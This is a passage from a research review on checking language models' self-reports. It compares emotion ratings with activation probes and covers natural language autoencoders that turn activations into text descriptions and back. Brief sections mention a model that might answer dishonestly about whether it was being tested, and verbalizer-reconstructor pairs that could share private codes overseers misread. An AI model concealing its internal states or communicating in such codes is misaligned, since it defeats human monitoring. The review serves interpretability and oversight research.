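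No correction can account for choices a researcher made after seeing the data. Dadfar states that the word families came from an earlier study of Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, before any activations were recorded. But the methods section describes them as groups of terms that emerged in the runs of the open models, which would explain why Llama and Qwen have different families. Dadfar also says the pairings followed from the words' meanings. This is plausible for "loop" and autocorrelation, but it's harder to see why "mirror" should go with slow waves in the activations.

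Dadfar acknowledges that the study wasn't preregistered, meaning the planned analysis wasn't published beforehand. Makin and Orban de Xivry think exploratory work like this justifies further research but not strong conclusions.

### What a preregistered repeat should fix

A replication should test one main prediction, such as that loop words correlate more strongly with autocorrelation in self-descriptions than in other texts. The researchers should fix the word list, the layer and the formula for autocorrelation before they generate any text. They also need a rule for handling runs that get stuck in repetition, which could have high autocorrelation whatever the model wrote about itself. Dadfar excluded nine such runs out of 50 from one steering analysis.

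The researchers could control for length by analysing the same number of tokens from every run. They may not need new data for a first check, because Dadfar has publicly archived the results of the 50 Llama runs and the analysis code.

The control texts should have the same format as the self-descriptions. Dadfar asked commercial models for 1,500 numbered observations about a forest at dawn, and the responses contained no introspective words, but those models' activations aren't public. Llama could write 1,000 numbered observations about a roller coaster instead. It would also help to compute the correlation for every word that occurs about as often as the loop words, rather than for ten hand-picked ones, and see how many correlate as strongly.

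The main result should be the difference between the two correlations. Fisher's test needs about 92 texts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 0.44 and 0.05, or about 210 if the true difference is closer to the one between the rank correlations. Both numbers may be too low, because small studies tend to overestimate effects.

Dadfar also proposes testing whether, within a single run, autocorrelation is higher in the passages where the model writes "loop" than in the rest of the answer. Differences in length between runs couldn't produce this result, but a repetitive passage still could.

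## Emotion ratings against activation probes

Dadfar had to decide which activation statistic a word like "loop" should match. Researchers who ask for a rating can avoid that decision by building a probe for the concept they ask about. For example, they can ask a model how happy it is on a scale from 0 to 9 and compare the answer with the output of a happiness probe. Both are numbers, so the comparison needs no reference text, encoder or judge. It is harder to determine what the probe measures and when to read it.

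### How an emotion gets an internal number

The usual way to build a probe starts from two sets of texts that differ in the emotion and as little else as possible. Martorell (2026) used this method in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* to build probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. The paper first appeared in March, but the following details come from a heavily revised version that Martorell and Bianchi published in October.

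For the wellbeing probe, a model answered 20 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is. It answered each one twice, once under a standing instruction to be happy and once under an instruction to be sad. The researchers averaged the activations over the responses of each kind and computed a direction for each layer:

$$v \propto \frac{\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}}{\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{Var}^{+}+\mathrm{Var}^{-}\right)}$$

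Here $\bar h^{+}$ and $\bar h^{-}$ are the mean activations of the happy and sad responses, and Var is the variance of each number in the activation. The division applies to each number separately, and the result is scaled to length 1. The probe score of a new activation is its dot product with *v*.

An invented example, with only two numbers per activation, shows why the division matters. Suppose the happy responses average (3, 40), the sad ones average (1, 20), and the variances are 1 and 400. The plain difference, (2, 20), points almost entirely along the second number, even though that number separates the two groups by only one standard deviation and the first separates them by two. Dividing by the variances gives (2, 0.05), which points along the more reliable first number. In Google's Gemma 3 models, one number in the activations has a very large variance, and without the division,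 the contrast between the two sets of texts disappeared or reversed over whole ranges of layers.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built probes for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character experienced it. The researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions that accounted for half of the variation in activations on emotionally neutral texts, because these could change a score for reasons unrelated to emotion.

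### Checks with new texts and steering

A probe should at least work on texts that were not used to build it. Martorell and Bianchi tested their probes on 20 such texts for each end of each scale, all short, such as "I feel light and excited about today." The average scores for the two ends were between 1.5 and 6.3 standard deviations apart, depending on the model and the concept. These figures are somewhat too high because Martorell and Bianchi chose the layer that best separated the same texts.

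Steering tested whether the model uses the direction, which separating texts doesn't show. The model wrote two responses to the same message, one with the direction added to its activations and one with it subtracted. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then judged which response sounded happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive. It was correct in 63% to 97% of pairs, with a median of 82%, where guessing would give 50%.

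The final check used longer conversations like those in the main experiment. The researchers told the model to respond "in the happiest way possible" or in the opposite way, deleted this instruction, and then scored the response with the probe. The scores under the two instructions differed in the expected direction for every model and concept, and the difference was significant in all but one case.

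These are good results, but all three checks concern how a text sounds, and none tests whether the probe would detect a state the model did not express.

Steering can affect choices as well as tone. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of 64 activities and calculated a chess-style Elo score for each. Scores ranged from 583 for helping to defraud elderly people to 2,465 for being trusted with something important. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model processed an activity's description raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. The directions therefore influence the model's stated preferences, which are a kind of self-report.

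### Reading a rating between the digits

Martorell and Bianchi asked models questions such as "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" and requested only a number. A model tends to give the same one or two numbers again and again, which leaves little to correlate with a probe. The probabilities behind the answer are more informative. If $p_i$ is the probability that the answer begins with the digit *i*, rescaled so that the ten probabilities add up to 1, the expected rating is

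$$E[\text{rating}] = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,p_i$$

Suppose a model's probabilities for its rating are 10% for 5, 60% for 7 and 30% for 8. Its most likely answer is 7 and its expected rating is 7.1. In another conversation, the probabilities are 45% for 7, 40% for 8 and 15% for 9. The most likely answer is still 7, but the expected rating is 7.7.

On 32,000 answers, the expected rating was a better measure than a single digit. For wellbeing, the expected rating had a correlation of 0.44 with the probe, read after the question, compared with 0.35 for the most likely digit and 0.31 for a digit sampled from the model's probabilities.

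This method requires the output probabilities, which some commercial systems don't provide. Like the confidence scores in Ferrara's benchmark, it can also reveal information that no user would see in the answers. A researcher who reports a match between expected ratings and a probe should therefore also report the match for the digits the model actually writes.

### The state before the question and the state after it

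Martorell and Bianchi tested eight models: three of Meta's Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters), four Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. Sixty were on everyday topics, such as repairing a tap, and 40 on topics chosen to evoke one end of a scale, such as another rejected job application. "Focus" meant being focused rather than distracted, not which words the model attended to.

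After each response, the researchers asked the model for a rating in a separate copy of the conversation, so that earlier ratings did not appear in later turns. They read the probe before and after the rating question. For comparison, they also read it at the start of the model's next ordinary response, after a normal user message.

With eight models and four concepts, there were 32 combinations. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings within conversations the matching probe explained:

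| When Martorell and Bianchi read the probe | Combinations with a positive, significant association | All 32 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| During the response before the question | 2.0% (13 combinations) | 1.0% |
| At the start of the answer to the question | 13.6% (19 combinations) | 8.4% |
| At the start of the next ordinary response | 1.5% (4 combinations) | 0.5% |

The middle column averages over a different set of combinations in each row, and including only the significant ones raises the averages. The last column is therefore the fairer comparison, but both columns show the same pattern.

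Someone who asks a model how happy it is usually wants to know about its state before the question. The ratings contained almost no information about that state, at least as the probe measures it. Asking instead how happy the model had felt while writing its last response hardly helped. It raised the standardised slope of ratings on the probe by at most 0.05, which means that a difference of one standard deviation in the probe went with at most 0.05 standard deviations more difference in ratings.

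Asking a model about its own feelings moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of an ordinary response. Questions about the user's feelings moved it by 2.8, and questions about the length or formality of the last response had a similar effect. On average, the models appeared less happy, less interested, less focused and more impulsive after any of these questions.

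The lower happiness scores may come from the question format rather than from models disliking being asked. All the questions used the same template and required a bare number as the answer. A probe that responds to tone could easily give a lower happiness score just before a single digit than just before a paragraph of friendly advice. The effect might be smaller if the model could answer in a sentence, but Martorell and Bianchi tested no other format.

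The question changed the order of the scores as well as shifting them. A constant shift, such as lowering every score by 3, would preserve their order and not affect a correlation. Readings at the start of two successive ordinary responses correlated at 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the concept. Readings after the question correlated at only 0.00 to 0.17 with those from the next ordinary response. Psychologists face a similar problem, since asking people to report an emotion can change their physiological response to it.

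The stronger match after the question is also hard to interpret. The probe reads the activation from which the model produces the digit, so the reading may already reflect the chosen number. If the happiness direction partly encodes "I am about to give a high happiness rating", it will correlate with the rating even if the model has no other state to report. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge this possibility. They also found that the probe predicted the happiness rating well only after the happiness question. After a question about the length of the response, the slope was 0.07 instead of 0.33. They conclude that a rating is tied to the state its own question produces, but they would see the same result if the probe were detecting the upcoming number.

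### Whether a rating follows its own concept

If a happiness rating measures happiness, it should match the happiness probe better than it matches the probes for interest, focus or impulsivity. When the probes were read after the question, the rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with the 8 expected by chance with four probes. In Llama 3B, the focus rating had a slope of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe, 0.43 with the interest probe and 0.03 with the focus probe.

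A more sensitive test did find that ratings tracked their own probes slightly better than expected by chance. On average, a rating's slope with its own probe was 0.08 lower than its slope with the strongest of the other three. If the probes had been assigned to the concepts at random, the average difference would have been 0.15.

The probes were not the main reason for this lack of specificity, as similarities between them explained at most 11% of the variation in how strongly ratings matched the wrong probes. Ratings of different concepts had an average correlation of 0.23 with each other, while probe scores had almost no correlation after the question and a slight negative correlation before it. The ratings therefore share something that the probes don't, perhaps a general impression of how well the conversation is going.

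The ratings were not very specific to the model either. Martorell and Bianchi also asked the models how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the user seemed. The slopes between the models' self-ratings and their ratings of the user were 0.27 to 0.38, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for their ratings of "the assistant", the model described in the third person. For focus, the self-rating was closer to the rating of the user than to the rating of the assistant.

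Yet steering changed the ratings as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. Adding the direction rather than subtracting it raised wellbeing ratings by 2.1 points on average and the others by 0.9 to 1.0. Ratings moved significantly the wrong way in two combinations. Reports can thus depend causally on a direction and still measure it poorly, because other things can affect them too.

The first of two further tests of the steering result compared each probe with 20 random directions of the same length. In Llama 3B, steering with the probe changed the rating more than any of the random directions did for interest, focus and impulsivity, but not for wellbeing. In Llama 1B, it did so only for wellbeing, and some random directions changed a rating by almost 4 points. A rating change with the expected sign is weak evidence if almost any disturbance can produce one.

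The second test, also in Llama 3B, varied when the steering took place:

| Concept in Llama 3B | Steering before the question | Steering from the question onwards | Steering throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −0.01 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Focus | 0.81 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Impulsivity | 0.04 | 1.36 | 1.54 |

The numbers are changes in the rating, in points. Steering only the response before the question barely changed any rating, even though it moved the probe score for that response by 9 to 16 standard deviations. Steering the whole conversation up to the question did change the focus rating. Otherwise, the ratings depended on the model's state while it was answering. They therefore satisfy Lindsey's grounding criterion for that moment, but they aren't reports on the earlier state.

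Larger models did not report their earlier state better. The association between ratings and probe readings taken before the question did not change significantly with size in either the Llama or the Gemma family. Larger models did distinguish more clearly between themselves and the user. These results may not hold for the largest commercial models, because all the models tested are small by current standards and ran in a compressed form that could affect both ratings and probes.

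### What changed between March and October

In the March version, Martorell concluded nearly the opposite, that numeric ratings were a viable tool for tracking emotional states alongside probes. In 40 conversations with Llama 3B, Martorell found rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 between the ratings and probe readings taken before the question. In Llama 8B, the probe explained up to about 93% of the variation in ratings.

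In October, the slopes before the question in Llama 3B ranged from 0.01 to 0.06, and none was significant. The revised conclusion is that a rating should be used to measure a state only if there is evidence that it tracks the state before the question.

Both versions compared ratings with a probe reading from before the question, so the timing doesn't explain the difference. Part of it may come from the statistics. Consider two invented conversations with three turns each:

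| Conversation | Probe scores | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a wedding | 7, 8, 9 | 8, 7, 6 |
| A rejected job application | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |

Over all six turns, the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, is 0.84, and Spearman's rank correlation is 0.54. But within each conversation, the rating falls whenever the probe score rises, so both correlations are −1. The pooled figures are positive only because the wedding is a happier topic. A model could produce them by rating the topic, without tracking its own state.

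Spearman's correlation suits ratings better than Pearson's because the step from 7 to 8 need not mean the same as the step from 2 to 3. The March version also used isotonic R², the share of variation explained by the best-fitting curve that never falls. None of these three measures solves the problem of pooling conversations. The October version uses a mixed model, which in simplified form is

$$r_{ct} = a + \beta s_{ct} + \gamma \ln t + u_c + w_c \ln t + e_{ct}$$

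Here $r_{ct}$ is the rating in conversation *c* at turn *t*, and $s_{ct}$ is the probe score. The terms $u_c$ and $w_c$ give each conversation its own starting level and drift over time, $\gamma$ is the average drift, $a$ is a constant, and $e_{ct}$ is the remaining error. The slope $\beta$ mainly shows whether the rating is higher than expected for that conversation and turn when the probe score is also higher than expected.

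Allowing for drift can also remove a real effect. If a model gradually became happier and reported it correctly, the drift terms would absorb much of the match between its ratings and the probe scores. But this doesn't explain the October result, because the average wellbeing rating rose by 0.70 points over ten turns while the probe score fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Ratings and probe scores also moved in opposite directions for interest and focus. Without the drift terms, 7 of the 32 associations were significantly positive and 11 significantly negative.

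The two versions also differ in the number of conversations and the choice of topics, so the statistics may not be the only reason for the reversal. A future study could avoid the ambiguity by reporting both pooled correlations and slopes within conversations. If only the pooled correlations were high, that would mean the ratings distinguished between topics better than between moments within a conversation.

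### Self-rated sentiment in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic compares ratings with probes in its own, much larger models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, describes automated interviews in which another Claude model asked Mythos 5 about its circumstances. Each of 41 opening questions, on subjects such as consciousness and being retired, was used in about 40 interviews. Mythos 5 rated its sentiment about circumstances that might be unwelcome from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive). The average was 4.51, slightly above neutral.

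Anthropic then correlated these ratings with 57 emotion probes of the kind Sofroniew and colleagues built. The Spearman correlations ranged from −0.37 for "exasperated" to 0.40 for "refreshed". The strongest correlations had the expected signs, positive for pleasant emotions and negative for unpleasant ones. The researchers also looked at the interviews where ratings and probes differed most, and found no clear case of the model concealing an internal state.

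However, they read the probes after the question, at the start of the turn in which the model gave its rating, so their correlations correspond to Martorell and Bianchi's second reading, which had the stronger match. A correlation of 0.40 corresponds to about 16% of the variation in ranks. This is close to 13.6%, but the models, questions and statistics are too different for a direct comparison. The correlation also covers interviews on different subjects, so the subject alone could raise or lower both the rating and the probe score, as with the wedding and the job application. Correlations among interviews that began with the same question would be more informative.

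The probes' emotion readings also became more positive when Anthropic introduced the questions with "Hello, this is an interview from the Anthropic Model Welfare team". Anthropic notes that its models also report positive feelings about its welfare work. But the polite greeting and the word "welfare" might raise the scores by themselves, and Anthropic cautions that the probes respond to surface wording. A welfare team that announces itself may therefore get more positive readings than the model would show in ordinary use.

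Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview instead compares activation probes with a judge model's scores for the emotions Claude expressed. Claude answered 450 questions about its circumstances, and the correlations between the judge's scores and the probes ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence. In one answer, Claude described "something that functions like resistance" and added that it was not exactly distress. The judge scored this answer only 1.2 out of 10 for negative emotion, while the probes for depression-related concepts were two standard deviations above their mean. Anthropic found that such disagreements were most common when Claude described an emotion without expressing it.

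Later models have given similar ratings. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5's view of its circumstances as stable and mildly positive, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1's self-rated sentiment is in line with that of other recent models. These similarities are evidence that the ratings are consistent across models, but they don't show that the ratings are accurate.

### A felt state, a tone or a situation

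A probe for sadness might respond to a state of the model, to the tone of the text it is about to write, or to something sad in the conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities, and their results mostly support the last two.

One experiment used eight messages to which Claude would probably respond with a different emotion from the user's. In one, the user complained that Claude's last answer was useless. The probe scores at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to those at the start of Claude's response (r = 0.11). The scores at the start of the response predicted the scores during the response well (r = 0.87), so at that point the probes mostly measured the emotional content of what Claude was about to write.

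The same probes also track other characters' emotions. In one test, a text gave two people different emotions and then mentioned each person again. When the text returned to the first person, the probe for that person's emotion rose, while the probe for the other person's stayed low. The researchers also built separate probes for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker in a conversation. The two sets pointed in different directions, but they hardly changed when "Human" and "Assistant" became "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model seems to represent emotions by who is speaking, with no special direction for its own.

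A probe can respond to a danger that nobody in the conversation feels. In one message, a user claims to feel great after taking a painkiller and asks for help getting more. Changing the dose in the message from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams raised the "terrified" probe's activation while Claude was still reading. The user's mood had not changed, so the probe must have reflected the meaning of the situation.

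Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a more lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character hid an emotion or talked about something unrelated to it. The classifier chose the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by guessing. But the passages it scored highest in ordinary documents contained little recognisable emotion, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. They suggest that if the model tracks a lasting state, it may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read, or use attention to retrieve it from earlier text when needed.

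A self-rating and an emotion probe can agree because both respond to the conversation. In Anthropic's interviews with Mythos 5, for example, the sentences with the highest sadness scores were mostly about its conversations ending and not being remembered, a theme that appeared 8.5 times as often in those sentences as in its answers overall. A low sentiment rating in such an interview would match the sadness probe, but both might only reflect that forgetting is a sad subject. A mismatch also doesn't prove that a report is false. A model could correctly report that it feels fine while writing a letter of condolence, and the probe would still detect the sadness of the letter.

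Researchers could reduce this ambiguity by comparing each self-rating with the probes for both speakers. If a model's happiness rating matched the probe for the user's happiness as closely as the probe for its own, the model would probably be describing the mood of the conversation. Researchers could also look for a reference that depends less on emotional language. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) argue in *How's It Going?* that reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, uses a "functional welfare axis" in its activations. Such an axis might be easier to separate from tone if researchers could check it against how well a task is going. Steering along the axis changes models' self-reports, but as the results for emotion probes show, this doesn't establish that the reports follow the axis without steering.

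## Turning descriptions back into activations

A probe covers only the concepts its builders chose, and a comparison of texts requires a reference description of the activation. A researcher can avoid both limits by predicting the activation from only the description being scored, then measuring how close the prediction comes to the recorded numbers. If it comes close, the description must contain information about the activation, whatever words it uses.

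### Predicting where a feature is active

The simplest version is simulation scoring, the method behind the simulator scores in Li and colleagues' experiment. For a feature with direction *v*, the simulator uses a description *E* to predict the feature's activity at each token *t* of a text *x*. The score is the average correlation with the real values over many texts:

$$\text{score}(E) = \operatorname{mean}_x\ \operatorname{corr}_t\big(h_t(x)\cdot v,\ \hat a_t(x,E)\big)$$

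In this formula, $h_t(x)$ is the activation at token *t* and $\hat a_t(x,E)$ is the simulator's prediction.

Suppose a feature has the values 0, 1, 0, 0 and 9 on the words "The nurse forgot the insulin". A simulator given the description "names of medicines" might predict 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, which correlates with the real values at 0.99. Given "medical words", it might also predict 10 for "nurse", which would lower the correlation to 0.70. But "the last word of a sentence" leads to the same predictions as "names of medicines" and also scores 0.99, so other sentences are needed to tell the two descriptions apart.

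In 2023, Bills and colleagues automated this kind of test for neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Šekrst and Geld (2026) recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that Bills and colleagues warned that a label can score well by capturing something merely correlated with the feature, and then fail on different data.

### Models that explain their own features

Li and colleagues used simulation scores to find out whether a model describes its own features better than other models do. They inserted a feature's direction into a model in place of a word and trained the model to answer with the feature's description. All the features came from Llama-3.1-8B, but several different models learned to explain them. The researchers then tested these explainers on new features, on whole activations and on differences between two activations. The table shows average correlations,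 multiplied by 100:

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B in Li and colleagues | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations matched beforehand | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not matched | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

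Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than Qwen3-8B explained it and, on whole activations, better than a Llama model almost nine times its size. But Llama-3-8B, a close relative, did equally well. Li and colleagues suggest that an explainer does better the more its activations resemble the target's. The two 70B rows support this, since learning a conversion between the two models' activations before the main training raised the score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. The advantage of self-explanation may therefore come mainly from receiving the vector in a familiar format rather than from privileged access.

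The advantage was greatest with little training data. With 0.8% of the features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the results of interventions, which requires no simulator. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B". An explainer model had to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. After training, Qwen's predictions about itself were exactly right in 83.4% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B's predictions about Qwen were right in 58.1%. Without training, Qwen was right in only 8.9% of cases. It predicted a change 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers would change.

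The training changed only the explaining copy and left the target frozen. A trained explainer therefore describes the model as it was before this training, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strict sense.

### Natural language autoencoders

Simulation scoring tests a description of one feature across many texts. A self-report usually concerns a single moment, so a closer counterpart would be a description of the whole activation at one token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of models to produce such descriptions and convert them back:

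1. The researchers record an activation *h* of the target model at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token. It writes a description *z* of four or five short snippets.
3. The reconstructor, a second copy that ends at the layer from which *h* came, receives only the description. A learned conversion turns its activation at the last token into a prediction of *h*.
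4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to make better predictions and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make good predictions possible.

With *V* for the verbalizer and *R* for the reconstructor, both minimise the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

If the reconstruction also has length 1, the squared error equals 2(1 − cos), where cos is the cosine between the activation and its reconstruction. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, write the verbalizer's reward in this form. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with that of always predicting the mean activation $\bar h$:

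$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the mean. Cosine similarity can make the same reconstruction look much better. Suppose the activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a squared error of 0.2 and an FVE of 0.6. Always predicting the mean would give an average cosine of 0.71, even though that prediction contains no information about the particular activation.

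Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote summaries of many texts, imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training both copies on these summaries gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The main training raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models, and from 0.38 to 0.71 for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended with "had to grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended that line with "rabbit".

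### From a trained reader to a self-report

These descriptions are not self-reports, because the target model answers no questions. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, but it receives one vector instead of a conversation, and its reward depends only on the reconstruction. A high FVE is therefore evidence about the trained reader, not about the model's own reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see advantages in not questioning the model, because a model asked afterwards whether a conversation had been a test could draw new conclusions from the whole conversation or answer dishonestly.

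A researcher could score an ordinary self-report this way by giving it to the reconstructor in place of the verbalizer's text and comparing the reconstructed activation with the one the model had before the question. The reconstructor would first need training on first-person reports, because it has learned only from snippets in the verbalizer's style.

The score would also need a different baseline. A report such as "I was concentrating on the date" describes so little of an activation that it would get a low FVE even if it were true. A fairer test would be whether the activation reconstructed from the report is closer to the right activation than to activations from other conversations. The report should also score higher than a false alternative such as "I was concentrating on the witness".

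*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar test with short third-person accounts of conversations. For each of about 95 conversations per model, another model wrote a true account of one aspect, then made false versions by changing one or two claims. Denamganaï used the reconstructor to turn all the accounts into activations and compared them with either the real activation or the reconstruction of the verbalizer's text. The resulting ranking of the accounts is scored as a gain, where 0% is no better than ranking with evidence from the wrong conversation and 100% is a perfect ranking.

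For Qwen2.5-7B, the gains were 58% to 74% in identifying which conversation an account described. In picking the true account from the false versions, the gains were only about 18% for Qwen2.5-7B and at most 28% for Gemma 3 12B. After Denamganaï paraphrased the true account, neither model had a significant gain. Current reconstructors could therefore probably link a self-report to the right conversation, but they might not distinguish the date from the witness.

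### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that this weakness lies in the criterion itself. They imagine a description that lists the words a state responds to, such as "sorry", and then adds that the model is trying to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough to locate the activation. The claim about breaking bad news is the actual explanation, but replacing it with a false one affects the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstruction. A description can therefore be enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

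Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that a description's truth affects reconstruction. Deleting a single true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. However, the effect was noisy, and all the claims were about the input text rather than what the model was doing with it, which is what Šekrst and Geld worry about.

Editing descriptions provides a better reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, in the description of the couplet. They turned the original and edited descriptions into activations and added the difference to Claude's activation at the line break. About half the time, the second line then ended in "mouse" or "house". In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. Claude then gave more of the odd numbers the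 user had requested.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these states influence the output, but not that the descriptions of them are accurate. The second state could be a belief about rewards or simply a representation of the instructions, and the same edit would work on either. Their objection to the reconstruction score seems right. The steering tests give separate evidence about what a state does, so researchers should report them alongside the FVE.

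In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much single claims in a description affect the reconstructed activation. The released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on a rescaled cosine, where 0 is the average for mismatched activations and 1 is perfect. But when Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time, the reconstruction became clearly worse for only about 2% of them. The 2% is a lower bound because the method isn't very sensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even if the main test missed claims at the same rate, the reconstruction would not depend on the large majority of claims. Dingeto concludes that the score mostly reflects the general topic, and that many of the specific facts are not in the activation.

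The causes of an answer are especially hard to recover. Denamganaï found that a probe could detect from a model's activation whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer, but the verbalizer's descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and found no improvement after the first 100 of 500 training rounds. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe result suggests instead that, at least in the two models tested, the information is present but mentioning it does little to improve the reconstruction.

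Researchers disagree about whether longer training makes false details more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate was substantial but stayed roughly constant. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour.

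Chen attributes part of the problem to predicting a single activation. If one description fit two separate groups of activations and another fit a single broad group with the same centre and spread, both descriptions would get the same reward from the best single prediction. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description and slowed the growth of unsupported details in three model families.

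Bazzani and Mossing instead added 50 rounds in which a judge model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but when they used the judge throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague. Such a judge also can't check claims about the model's own processing.

### Restated text and private codes

A verbalizer could also succeed by repeating the text the model has just read. The reconstructor consists of most of a language model, so it could process the repeated text and arrive at nearly the same activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some verbatim quotes in their descriptions. The descriptions could not repeat the whole text because they had fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer.

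*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested this objection with identical text. The experiment used three copies of each of four open models, with each copy fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without writing it. All three copies received the same prompts, which contained none of the words. The verbalizer, trained only on the original model, named a copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of the positions in this text and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. If the verbalizer were only restating the text, its answers would be the same for all three copies, so the secret words must have come from the activations. The test doesn't show where the other claims in the descriptions came from.

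Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave verbalizers vectors that no text had produced. They combined activations as in the word puzzle "king" minus "man" plus "woman", where the expected answer is "queen". With activations taken at the words themselves, the verbalizers named the expected answer in 80% to 87% of descriptions and almost never named the subtracted word.

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when given four to eight descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could infer the period and the native language well from the text alone. The verbalizer is also a language model, so it may have made some of these inferences itself instead of finding them in the activation.

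Bazzani and Mossing found that reconstruction kept improving after the first 100 rounds of training, but the descriptions became less informative about the period of a book and the methods behind mathematical answers. They think further training may replace details useful to an auditor with ones that help the reconstructor, including repeated text.

The reconstructor might also understand words in a way that no outsider does. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "witness" whenever it should write "date", and the reverse, and the reconstructor undid the swap. The activations it produced would be exactly the same. Denamganaï proves this for any consistent relabelling σ of the descriptions:

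$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V)=R\circ V$$

Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore cannot guarantee that people will understand the descriptions correctly. Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started an autoencoder from deliberately implausible descriptions. This autoencoder's FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version, but a judge considered only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard version's.

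Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs of a small artificial system where the true content of every activation was known. In each run, the reconstruction depended on false wording. When Dingeto switched to a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output, the share of these false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their influence, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

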